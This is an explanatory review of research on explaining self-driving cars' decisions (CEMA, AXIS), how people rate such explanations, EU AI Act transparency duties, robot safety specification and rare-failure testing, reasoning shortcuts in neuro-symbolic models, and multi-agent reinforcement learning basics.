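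## Explaining a vehicle's decisions to the people affected

When a self-driving car suddenly changes lane, a passenger may want to know why it didn't stay where it was. A causal explanation answers this kind of question, "why this and not that?", by naming something that made the difference. The test is a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if some circumstance had been different. If the self-driving car would have stayed in its lane had the car ahead not slowed down, then the slowing is a cause of the lane change.

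Researchers distinguish mechanistic reasons, which explain what caused an action, from teleological reasons, which explain what the action was for. In one scenario used to test IGP2, another car cuts in ahead of the self-driving car and slows down to turn, so the self-driving car changes lanes. The mechanistic reason is that the other car was slowing down, and the teleological reason is to reach the destination sooner. A passenger who hears only the teleological reason may still wonder why the other lane was faster.

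### How CEMA finds the reasons

The ELIAI project on questioning a self-driving car produced CEMA, a method that finds both kinds of reason for IGP2's decisions. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). Gyevnar was a PhD student under the project's three leaders (AIhub, *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár*, 2024).

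CEMA follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Lucas about how people choose which cause to mention. On this theory, people imagine alternatives that aren't too different from what happened, and pick the cause that most often goes together with the outcome. CEMA does the same with simulations:

1. Take a question about an action, such as a lane change. The researchers wrote each question by hand in a machine-readable form, so CEMA itself doesn't have to understand English.

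2. Rewind the scene until the action hasn't happened yet. To find purposes, CEMA rewinds to just before the action. To find mechanistic causes, it goes back further and also erases the car's previous action.

3. Simulate 100 futures from that point. IGP2 supplies the possible goals and paths of the other cars, and CEMA draws one for each car at random. IGP2 gives some paths almost no chance, so CEMA first evens out the probabilities:

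$$\phi_i=\frac{\theta_i+\alpha}{1+d\alpha}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is IGP2's probability for path $i$, $d$ is the number of paths, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With three paths, a path to which IGP2 assigns zero probability now appears in about 8 of the 100 futures.

4. To find the purpose, compare the futures in which the car took the action with those in which it didn't. For each part of the reward, such as journey time, smoothness or collisions, CEMA subtracts one average from the other:

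$$\Delta_j=\bar r_j^{\text{ with action}}-\bar r_j^{\text{ without action}}$$

The part with the largest difference, positive or negative, is the main purpose.

5. To find the mechanistic causes, describe each future by yes-or-no features, such as whether another car slows down, stops or turns. Then fit a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the probes for knowledge conflicts, to predict from these features whether the car takes the action. A feature with a large weight is a strong cause. CEMA does this separately for the time before the action and the time from its start onwards, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different times.

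6. Put the top-ranked reasons into a sentence. CEMA uses a program with fixed grammar rules instead of a language model, partly because language models hallucinate.

### Ten simulated futures

Here is an invented example with ten futures, using the same ten for both kinds of reason.

| Future | Car ahead slows down | Car behind speeds up | Our car changes lane | Seconds to destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
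| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 12 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 12 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 13 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 12 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 19 |
| 6 | no | no | yes | 11 |
| 7 | no | yes | no | 14 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 13 |
| 9 | no | yes | no | 14 |
| 10 | no | yes | no | 15 |

Our car changes lane in four futures out of five when the car ahead slows down, but in only one out of five when it doesn't, a difference of 60 percentage points. It changes lane in two futures out of five when the car behind speeds up and three out of five when it doesn't, a difference of 20 points in the other direction. The lane change therefore depends more on the car ahead. CEMA's regression finds the same kind of pattern, but weighs all the features at once.

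The lane change cuts the average journey from 15 seconds to 12, which suggests that its purpose is to save time. If none of the futures includes a collision, avoiding one can't be the purpose.

The table also shows a weakness in this comparison. Among the five futures in which the car ahead slows down, changing lane saves almost seven seconds. The overall average of three understates this saving because our car mostly changes lane when the traffic is slow. Gyevnar and colleagues compare their calculation to one used in randomised trials, but the planner chose the lane changes instead of assigning them at random. Rewinding only to just before the action probably reduces the problem, because by then the car ahead is already slowing down in every future.

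### Does CEMA find the right causes?

The researchers tested CEMA on the four scenarios from the original IGP2 paper. They asked it several questions about each and found that the causes it gave agreed with those in explanations IGP2's developers had already published. At the give-way junction, for example, CEMA answered that stopping would have made the journey longer, and that going caused no collision and was safe because the other car had stopped to turn left. In the queue scenario, it answered that the car would have slowed down and given way if the other driver hadn't stopped to leave a gap.

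Agreement with the developers is a sensible check, but there were only four scenarios, and the developers had designed each one to have a clear reason behind it.

CEMA also passed three robustness checks. With 20 cars on a wider road, there were 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still ranked the original causes highest. It found the right causes from far fewer than 100 futures, though with less confidence. Finally, the weights of the causes changed little when the researchers raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to about 32. The highest value makes all the listed paths almost equally likely. Given three paths, one with a probability of 90% would fall to 34%.

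### Ratings of CEMA's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues then compared CEMA's explanations with people's. They showed 54 Americans short animations of driving scenes and asked them to explain in their own words what the car did. For each of the four scenarios, they mixed 25 of the best human explanations with five from CEMA, and asked 200 other people to rate random selections on a five-point scale.

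Half the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew they came from the car. These raters scored CEMA's explanations about 0.16 points above the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who didn't know the source preferred CEMA's by a statistically significant margin. The human writers weren't driving experts, but matching them is still a good result for sentences as plain as "It will decrease the time to goal."

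The effect on trust was much smaller than the abstract's phrase "positive effect" might suggest. Half the raters answered nine questions about self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. The biggest difference was on whether the cars' decisions are predictable, which averaged 3.10 in the first group and 3.33 in the second. Confidence in self-driving cars differed little, at 2.65 and 2.70, and both groups were wary.

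All the raters saw a mixture of human and computer explanations, so this design can't show which kind raised trust. The paper points out that people who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, but people who already like self-driving cars may rate the cars' explanations more highly.

### Which kinds of explanation people like

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the full survey of 54 writers and 14 scenarios to study how people explain driving. Each writer watched seven scenes and responded to four prompts about each. They gave a plain description and explained why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanistic), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual).

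Another 382 people rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. Each watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it. The researchers averaged three of the ratings (satisfying, complete and detailed enough) into a single quality score.

In one scene, a car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. One explanation written for the purpose prompt, that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", scored 4.8 out of 5. Another, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06.

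On average, explanations from the purpose and mechanistic prompts received slightly higher ratings than those from the counterfactual prompt, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. For trust, both coefficients were only 0.04, and the range of uncertainty for the purpose prompt included zero.

The paper's bigger finding is that the best predictor of both quality and trust was how much purpose raters saw in an explanation, whichever prompt it came from. However, the same people rated purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have marked it generously on every scale. The comparison between prompts avoids that problem, and its effects were much smaller.

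Earlier experiments had found that people prefer counterfactual explanations, for example when a program judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a self-driving car as having goals and so want to hear about them. Another likely reason is that the counterfactual prompt asked the writers to change the scene rather than give an explanation, and for two of the scenes some writers couldn't think of a change that would work. The result therefore doesn't count against CEMA, which uses counterfactuals to find causes but usually states those causes as purposes and mechanisms.

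People also often combined kinds of explanation. Of the 986 rated explanations, 73% contained at least two kinds, and 38% of the plain descriptions mentioned a purpose although nobody had asked for one. The ratings did not differ by whether the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one. However, the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so this doesn't show how raters would judge explanations of a human driver. All the participants were in the United States.

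### AXIS: a language model that questions a simulator

CEMA needs hand-coded questions and a model that assigns probabilities to possible futures. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) replaced both with a language model and a simulator that it can question. Their system, AXIS, works in rounds:

1. The language model receives the user's question and a description of the scene in words and numbers.
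2. It picks one of four queries. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one perform a certain manoeuvre at a certain time, or ask what one was doing.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text.
4. The language model drafts an explanation and then asks another query or stops. It has at most ten rounds, after which it writes a final explanation from everything it has learned.

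DeepSeek R1 concluded that one other car caused the self-driving car's lane change. It reported that the self-driving car stayed in its lane both when the other car didn't make its manoeuvre and when the other car wasn't there.

The team tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. Two scenarios included irrational drivers and three had hidden vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Claude also used the explanation to try to identify the car's goal and its next action, each from four options. In the table, "alone" means the language model explained the scene without the simulator.

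| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, AXIS | Goal, alone | Goal, AXIS | Next action, alone | Next action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |
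| No explanation | – | – | 56% | – | 53% | – |

Explanations from the language models alone were about as useful for guessing the goal as no explanation. AXIS made the goal easier to guess for four of the five models, but it made the next action harder to predict for three. The margins of error are wide, at about ten percentage points either way.

The correctness scores probably make AXIS look better than it is. AXIS wrote an explanation in every round, and the reported scores are for the one Claude rated best, whereas the language model alone had no such choice. A fairer comparison would use AXIS's final explanation or give the model alone several tries too.

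No people took part in the evaluation, but Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with them. They noticed that Claude often gave low marks to explanations without exact times and distances, though a passenger might not want such detail. In the 2026 conference version, they connect AXIS to CEMA's underlying theory of how people choose causes.

Using a language model also brings back some problems that CEMA avoided. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (2026) warns that language models used as explainers tend to hallucinate, oversimplify and avoid conflict. In one round of the AXIS tests, Llama removed a vehicle that it hadn't considered before and then based its explanation on that result alone. But AXIS records every simulation, so someone could check whether the explanation matches the results.

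### When the simulator is wrong

One objection to both methods is that an explanation can only be as good as the simulator. For example, the methods can't produce an explanation involving cyclists if the simulator has none.

This objection has less force when the simulator uses the car's own predictions. Suppose IGP2 changed lane because it expected the car ahead to turn right, but that car went straight on. The prediction was wrong, but it was still the real reason for the lane change, so an explanation that cites it is faithful to the decision. *Cars that Explain*, Gyevnar's blog post for the Autonomous Agents Research Group, requires this sort of faithfulness from every explanation method.

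CEMA's explanations probably come close to describing how IGP2 planned the action, but CEMA can't guarantee that they do. It alters IGP2's probabilities before sampling possible futures, and it looks for features that correlate with the action instead of following the planner's calculation. Gyevnar and colleagues found that the causes CEMA identified hardly changed when they made the predictions much worse, but they changed only the probabilities of paths IGP2 had already listed. They didn't test what happens when a path is missing from the list, as it sometimes is when a real driver does something that IGP2's fixed manoeuvres don't include.

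Other vehicles' decisions are harder to explain because their planners are unknown. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) argues that causes are difficult to infer accurately without knowing what matters to a driver, such as speed or comfort. The paper presents a method that learns how much weight each driver gives these factors, and checks it against real driving data.

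### Trust that the car hasn't earned

A second objection is that explanations may raise trust whether or not the car deserves it. Passengers need calibrated trust, which is high when the car is right and low when it is wrong. The CEMA study couldn't test for this because the car drove sensibly in all four scenarios. A study that also included bad decisions could show whether an honest explanation of them makes people more cautious or a fluent one reassures them.

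The larger study came closer, because its trust question was whether the explanation let people judge when to trust the car and when not to. But people can feel able to judge this and still be wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can differ from objective measures, and they leave open whether purpose-based explanations help anyone predict what a car will do. The prediction tests in AXIS were a step toward finding out, although a language model took them rather than people.

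The way an explanation describes purpose can also mislead. After an accident, a company could say that the car "wanted to avoid the pedestrian", which makes the car sound like a responsible driver and draws attention away from the people who designed it. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that designers could also mislead people this way unintentionally.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Regulators have their own reasons for wanting explanations. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), by two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Edinburgh, compares research on explanation methods with the European Union's AI Act. It draws mainly on the proposal of April 2021, so details may differ in the final law, and it covers high-risk AI systems in general rather than cars.

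They argue that researchers usually treat transparency as an end in itself and try to reveal how an algorithm works. In the Act, transparency is a means to other ends, such as protecting people's rights and holding someone accountable, which changes what counts as a good explanation. An accountable system lets people work out who is to blame if its output is wrong. The explanation "It will decrease the time to goal" may satisfy a passenger, but an injured pedestrian would want to know who decided how much saving a few seconds mattered.

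The proposal contained two kinds of transparency duty. One was meant to help users, and required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, come with clear instructions, and allow effective human oversight. The other was meant to show that the developer had followed the law, through technical documents, risk management and automatic logs. An explanation method could help with both, but Gyevnar and colleagues warn against treating either duty as an engineering specification. They also doubt that overseers could "fully understand" the abilities and limits of a system as opaque as a large neural network, as the proposal required.

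The proposal left out a good deal that matters to someone building a system like CEMA:

- It didn't specify how much transparency is enough for a given use. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) makes the same complaint about the version that the European Parliament endorsed in March 2024, which set no precise threshold.
- It didn't require anyone to check what explanations do to the people who receive them, although a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none.
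- It didn't settle whether an explanation tool is part of the system it explains or a separate AI system. Gyevnar and colleagues want regulators to assess the two together, since a tool that works well with one system may mislead with another. It was also unclear whether a company that improved only the explanation tool would need to have the whole system certified again, which could discourage improvements.
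- Its rules on data were written for systems that learn from training sets, and it is unclear how they apply to planners.

Many developers could also certify their own systems, following technical standards that industry strongly influences. Gyevnar and colleagues expect those standards to favour paperwork that shows compliance over explanations that help users. Even a good explanation may not help the people affected much if the law gives them no way to act on it.

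## Safety requirements: stating, testing and guaranteeing them

Before a car or robot acts, its developers need to state what it must not do and collect evidence that it won't. A safety requirement is a condition on behaviour that someone can check. For example, "never come within two metres of the car in front" is a safety requirement, but "drive carefully" is too vague to check.

The evidence for a requirement can have one of three strengths:

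- **No failure seen in tests.** This is weaker than it sounds. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence.
- **An estimated failure rate.** The aircraft landing system that Lighthill described had evidence of this kind.
- **A proof under stated assumptions.** The rules that Z3 proved about GRIT's decision trees are examples. A proof covers every case that fits the assumptions and none that doesn't.

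A robot may be unsafe even if its safety function has been proved to work as specified. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified function, tested in a nuclear inspection scenario, that stops a robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. The paper notes that stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is in a hazardous place.

### One rule in temporal logic

Suppose a robot must never enter a certain zone until its gripper is empty. Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators for time: $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is always true, $\Diamond\varphi$ that it is true eventually, and $\varphi\,\mathcal U\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true. The robot's rule is:

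$$(\neg\,\text{in zone})\;\mathcal U\;(\text{gripper empty})$$

The usual "until" also requires the gripper to become empty at some point. A robot that held its load forever and never entered the zone would break this rule, although it had done nothing dangerous. To allow this, an engineer would have to add "or the robot always stays out of the zone".

Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives each run a score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. Engineers call it robustness, a narrower use of the word than the one for language models. If $d_t$ is the robot's distance outside the zone at time $t$ and $e_t$ is positive when the gripper is empty, the score is:

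$$\rho=\max_t\,\min\Big(e_t,\;\min_{s\le t}d_s\Big)$$

Here is an invented run, with both quantities on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Time | Distance outside zone | Gripper emptiness | Smallest distance so far | Smaller of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.1, so the robot narrowly kept the rule. If the gripper had emptied one step later, the score would have been −0.2, because the robot would already have been inside the zone.

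### Adding a rule to a demonstration

People often teach robots by demonstration, but some rules are much easier to state than to show. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) let a person demonstrate a movement and add a rule afterwards. They trained a neural network to produce a movement that minimises:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_d+\eta\,\mathcal L_c$$

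Here $\mathcal L_d$ is the average squared distance from the demonstration, $\mathcal L_c$ measures how badly the movement breaks the rule, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. The method calculates $\mathcal L_c$ in much the same way as the score above, but uses smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum so that the training software can calculate which small changes would help.

In the main test, a PR-2 robot poured rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The person steering it by remote control tended to tip the cup too early, so the researchers added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". Adding the rule reduced the violation, $\mathcal L_c$, from 0.0833 with imitation alone to 0.0038. It also made the movement stray further from the demonstration, raising $\mathcal L_d$ from 0.0033 to 0.0293. In a second task, the robot had to reach for one cube,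 and the added rules required it to avoid a bowl and visit another cube on the way. The violation fell from 0.1143 to 0.0104.

The robot is guaranteed to keep the rule only if the violation is zero, and it did not reach zero in either task. The paper also doesn't report how many ducks the robot spilled.

The robot tipped the cup later, as intended, but it also moved the cup to the container sooner, after which the rule no longer applied. That was a good solution here, but if moving the cup quickly had been dangerous, someone would have had to write a rule against it.

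The method also performed poorly on speed limits. In simulated two-dimensional movements, training with a speed limit reduced the violation only from 0.0098 to 0.0090, so the paper's claim that training almost completely minimised the violation "in all cases" is too strong.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Once a robot's controller is finished, engineers have to decide which situations to test it in. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, built a map of the robustness score as they tested. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicted the score for untested situations and estimated its own uncertainty. The next experiment was the situation $x$ with the highest value of:

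$$\alpha\,e^2(x)+(1-\alpha)\,s^2(x)$$

The first term estimates the map's error near $x$ from how badly the map predicts a nearby test when that test is left out. The second is the map's uncertainty at $x$, and $\alpha$ adjusts the balance between the two terms after each experiment.

They compared this method with random tests and with tests spread evenly over the possible situations, using three tasks for a simulated robot arm. They judged each method by how accurately its map predicted the scores of 1,000 other situations.

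| Task and rule | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube within one second | Cube's position | Beat both baselines at most test budgets |
| Don't drop a cube before it reaches the target | Cube's mass | Beat random tests, about equal to evenly spread ones |
| Slide a puck to a target, where it must stay | Target's position | Beat random tests, and beat evenly spread ones after 50 to 60 experiments |

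The second task was difficult because the score changed abruptly, while the Gaussian process assumes that it varies about equally smoothly everywhere. The arm easily carried cubes of up to 35 grams and couldn't lift those of 60 grams or more, but in between, a small change in mass could make it drop the cube at a different point.

In the third task, the researchers made the table more slippery than the one the controller had trained on. As expected, the arm failed when the target was near the far edge, because it knocked the puck off the table. The map also showed failures in one of the near corners, where the arm hit the puck too hard and couldn't get behind it in time to correct the shot. An engineer could retrain the controller on targets in that corner.

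### One failure in a million

A map of this kind shows where a system fails, but not how often it will fail in use. The obvious way to find out is to run many simulations and count the failures. If the true failure probability is $\mu$, the relative error after $N$ runs is roughly:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative error of 1% takes ten billion runs, or 317 years at one run per second. Accepting an error of 10% reduces this to just over three years. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires three million runs, or about five weeks. Engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software.

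Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a car's detector misses the vehicle ahead in 1% of camera images, and three misses in a row cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If the simulated detector instead misses half the time, one run in eight ends in a crash, which makes crashes $(0.5/0.01)^3$, or 125,000, times as likely as they should be. Dividing one-eighth by 125,000 gives one in a million again, and 100 runs are enough for a rough estimate.

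In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) applied this idea to a simulated car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the other car stops. The following car's detector had been trained on photographs of real traffic, and simulated images look too different to test it fairly. So they trained a small network to predict whether the detector would notice a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position, angle and how much of it was hidden. They then learned, over ten rounds of 100 runs, when to make the detector fail.

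| Method | Runs that ended in a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time | 748 of 1,000 | $4.8\times10^{-44}$ |
| Learned failures | 52 of 100 | $5.0\times10^{-15}$ |

The second method causes misses even when the other car is too far away to matter, so most of its crashes involve long strings of needless misses that would almost never happen in reality. The learned method causes extra misses only at distances where they could lead to a crash.

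It estimates about one crash in 200 trillion runs. Nobody could run enough plain simulations to check that, so the evidence doesn't fully support the abstract's claim of "accurate failure probabilities". The estimate also depends on how well the small network imitates the detector. Given one vehicle the detector saw and one it missed, the network rated the seen one as easier to detect only 78% of the time.

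A more serious problem is that the simulation draws each miss independently once it has set the other car's position and visible features. The researchers acknowledge that they left out weather and time of day, but fog that hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next. If one miss always led to two more, the probability of a crash in the three-miss example would be one in a hundred instead of one in a million.

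### Checking the estimates

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, chose failures common enough to check against 100,000 plain runs. A simulated car had to change lane around an obstacle, and errors in its perception could make it break four rules based on an international road traffic convention. Their new method works like this:

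1. Run 250 simulations and score each against the rule.
2. Discard the 25 safest.
3. Replace each with a copy of one of the others, up to the moment when that run became more dangerous than the discarded ones. Simulate the rest of the copy afresh, with new random errors.
4. Repeat until the remaining runs break the rule.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated probability is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of rounds, with a correction for the last step. A probability of one in ten takes about 22 rounds. The table lists the estimated number of failures per 100,000 runs.

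| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | 250 plain runs | New method | Version of the 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 1,200 | 880 | 0.7 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 200 | 0 | 150 | almost 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 360 | 0 | 470 | almost 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The new method's estimates were close to those from the plain runs for the first three rules, but about seven times as high for the fourth. Both estimates for the fourth rule are uncertain, because the plain runs produced only about five failures and the new method's margin of error was five times its estimate.

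The comparison with 250 plain runs also unfairly favours the new method, because the method starts with 250 runs and then partly repeats many of them. For the braking rule, the method would need about 59 rounds and nearly 1,500 partial runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy accept that reusing runs in this way makes a fair comparison difficult.

The last column is the most worrying, because it shows that a version of their own earlier method underestimated the first failure rate more than a thousandfold and did far worse on the others. It seems to have concentrated on a few improbable ways to fail and missed the common ones. This is a good reason not to rely on the earlier figure of one in 200 trillion, though it doesn't prove that figure wrong, since lane changing is a harder task than braking.

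### Models that cannot output a violation

Another approach is to design a learned model so that its output can never break the rule. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), by Ahmed, Vergari and others, does this in the last layer of a neural network. The layer gives zero probability to any output that breaks a logical constraint and rescales the rest:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)\,c(y')}$$

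Here $q$ is the probability before the constraint, and $c(y)$ is 1 if output $y$ satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a network reports the colour of a traffic light and chooses an action, and the constraint is that it must stop at a red light. With invented probabilities:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red, stop | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Red, go | 0.25 | 0 |
| Green, stop | 0.05 | 0.07 |
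| Green, go | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The constraint changes the more probable action from going, with a total probability of 0.55, to stopping, with 0.60. The total is easy to calculate for four outputs, but 30 yes-or-no outputs have over a billion combinations. The layer avoids listing every combination by using circuits, which represent the probabilities and the constraint compactly.

Like the proofs about GRIT's trees, this guarantee covers only the output. A network that outputs "green, go" at a red light satisfies the constraint but still runs the light. Temporal logic has the same limitation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that exact verification of a formula doesn't guarantee that its terms match the world.

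### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can mislabel what it detects and still get every training example right. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its training data records only whether a driver stopped. The model could label every pedestrian "red light" and every red light "pedestrian", and it would still stop at the right times and obey the constraint. If engineers installed it in an ambulance that may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, it would stop for red lights but not for pedestrians.

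In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a model is accurate but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. They conclude that these shortcuts are hard to deal with and cast doubt on how far people can trust or interpret existing models that combine neural networks with logic.

Even a small task can have many shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) trained a model to tell whether three bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Of the eight possible inputs, four are odd and four are even. The model can misread any odd input as another odd one, or any even input as another even one, and still answer correctly. That gives $4^4\times4^4=65{,}536$ ways to get every answer right, only one of which reads all the bits correctly.

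One remedy is to require the model to reconstruct the input from its concepts, so that it can't map different inputs to the same concepts. This still leaves $4!\times4!=576$ possible mappings, and in the experiment the model learned a wrong one. Labelling the concepts would give it direct evidence of what they mean, but people would have to supply the labels.

If a model can't determine which reading is right, it should at least be uncertain. Later work has pursued this idea. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites BEARS, a method by Marconato, van Krieken, Vergari and others for making models aware of their shortcuts, and a set of benchmarks for testing the quality of a model's concepts. It also cites a study by van Krieken, Minervini, Ponti and Vergari of shortcuts in models that treat concepts as independent.

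Some arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose the car knows that it must stop but can't tell whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. It should give each a probability of 50% and be certain that one of them is there. If it treats the two as independent, with probabilities $r$ and $p$, the probability of stopping is:

$$1-(1-r)(1-p)$$

With both at 50%, the chance of stopping is only 75%. To be certain of stopping, the model must set one of them to 100%. Training it to stop therefore pushes it to commit to one reading, even though the data can't show which is right.

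### Assistive and surgical robots

At the School, Ramamoorthy now directs a centre for robots and vehicles that assist people. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Ram Ramamoorthy to Lead Groundbreaking Centre for AI for Assistive Autonomy* (2024) puts the centre's grant at £6 million and lists feeding, surgery and driving as possible uses. Another university notice gives his share as £5 million, which fits the £15 million that UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* reports for three researchers.

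The centre's plans include helping people to cook and wash, assessing surgeons' skills, and keeping older people driving safely for longer, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Assistive Care in the Kitchen*. A project called Safe AI for Surgical Assistance funded the School's earlier study of demonstrations, in 2020, but the robot in that study handled ducks and cubes rather than patients.

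UKRI describes the goal as systems that each user can teach. This would make safety evidence harder to collect, because tests of a robot as delivered don't cover what it does after its owner has taught it something new. The developers could keep some rules fixed, such as keeping a spoon away from a person's face until their mouth is open. However, it would be difficult to recognise an open mouth in someone who has a tremor or is trying to speak.

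## Agent modelling and learning among other learners

A robot that keeps learning after delivery is hard to test and causes trouble for any other learner working beside it. Suppose two warehouse robots keep meeting in a narrow aisle. One learns to wait because the other always goes first. Meanwhile, the other has also learned to wait, so now neither moves, even though each adapted sensibly to what the other used to do.

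In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn from reward in a shared environment. Related work at Edinburgh covers both better ways for a group of agents to learn together and agent modelling, in which one agent predicts another's actions, goals or beliefs from what it observes.

### Stochastic games

The standard description of these situations is the stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook that grew partly out of a 2017 tutorial by Albrecht and Peter Stone, define it by these parts:

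- a set of agents, numbered $1$ to $n$
- a set of states, some of which end the game
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$
- a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$
- a reward function $R_i(s,a,s')$ for each agent
- a probability for each possible starting state

At every step, each agent sees the state and draws an action from its policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h)$, where $h$ is the history so far. The game then moves to a new state and pays each agent its reward. Agent $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of

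$$G_i=\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The group's favourite example is level-based foraging. Agents move around a grid collecting food, and every agent and food item has a level. Agents can pick up an item only if the levels of those lifting it add up to at least the item's level, so two level-1 agents have to lift a level-2 item together. The state records where everything is and which items remain. Rewards may be the same for every agent or go only to those that lifted the item.

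In many games the agents see only part of the state. A robot in the group's simulated warehouse, for example, sees just the three-by-three block of squares around it.

### Why several learners are harder than one

Take a game with two agents, and assume for simplicity that agent 2 looks only at the current state. From agent 1's side, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a_1$ is

$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

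The rules of the game, $T$, stay fixed, but $\pi_2$ changes whenever agent 2 learns something. $P_1$ therefore changes too, which is called non-stationarity, and what agent 1 learned earlier may no longer be true.

The textbook's coordination game shows the effect with four numbers. Both agents receive the amount in the cell.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 |
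| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 10 |

If agent 2 plays A 90% of the time, A earns agent 1 an average of 9 and B earns it 1. If agent 2 shifts to playing A only 20% of the time, the averages become 2 and 8. Agent 1's best action changes from A to B, even though the payoff for each pair of actions is the same.

The same game has more than one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Both agents playing A is one equilibrium, and both playing B is another. Both tossing a coin is a third, but it is worth only 5 on average. The payoffs do not favour A over B, so two agents that learned with different partners could each have a policy that worked well before but score 0 when paired with each other.

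Agents can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine learning algorithms on a game with three actions, relabelled here as A, B and C. Both agents earn 10 if they both play A or both play C, and 2 if they both play B. If one plays A and the other C, both receive a penalty. Any other combination earns nothing. With a penalty of 100, an agent that can't tell whether its partner will play A or C loses 45 on average by playing either, but never loses anything by playing B.

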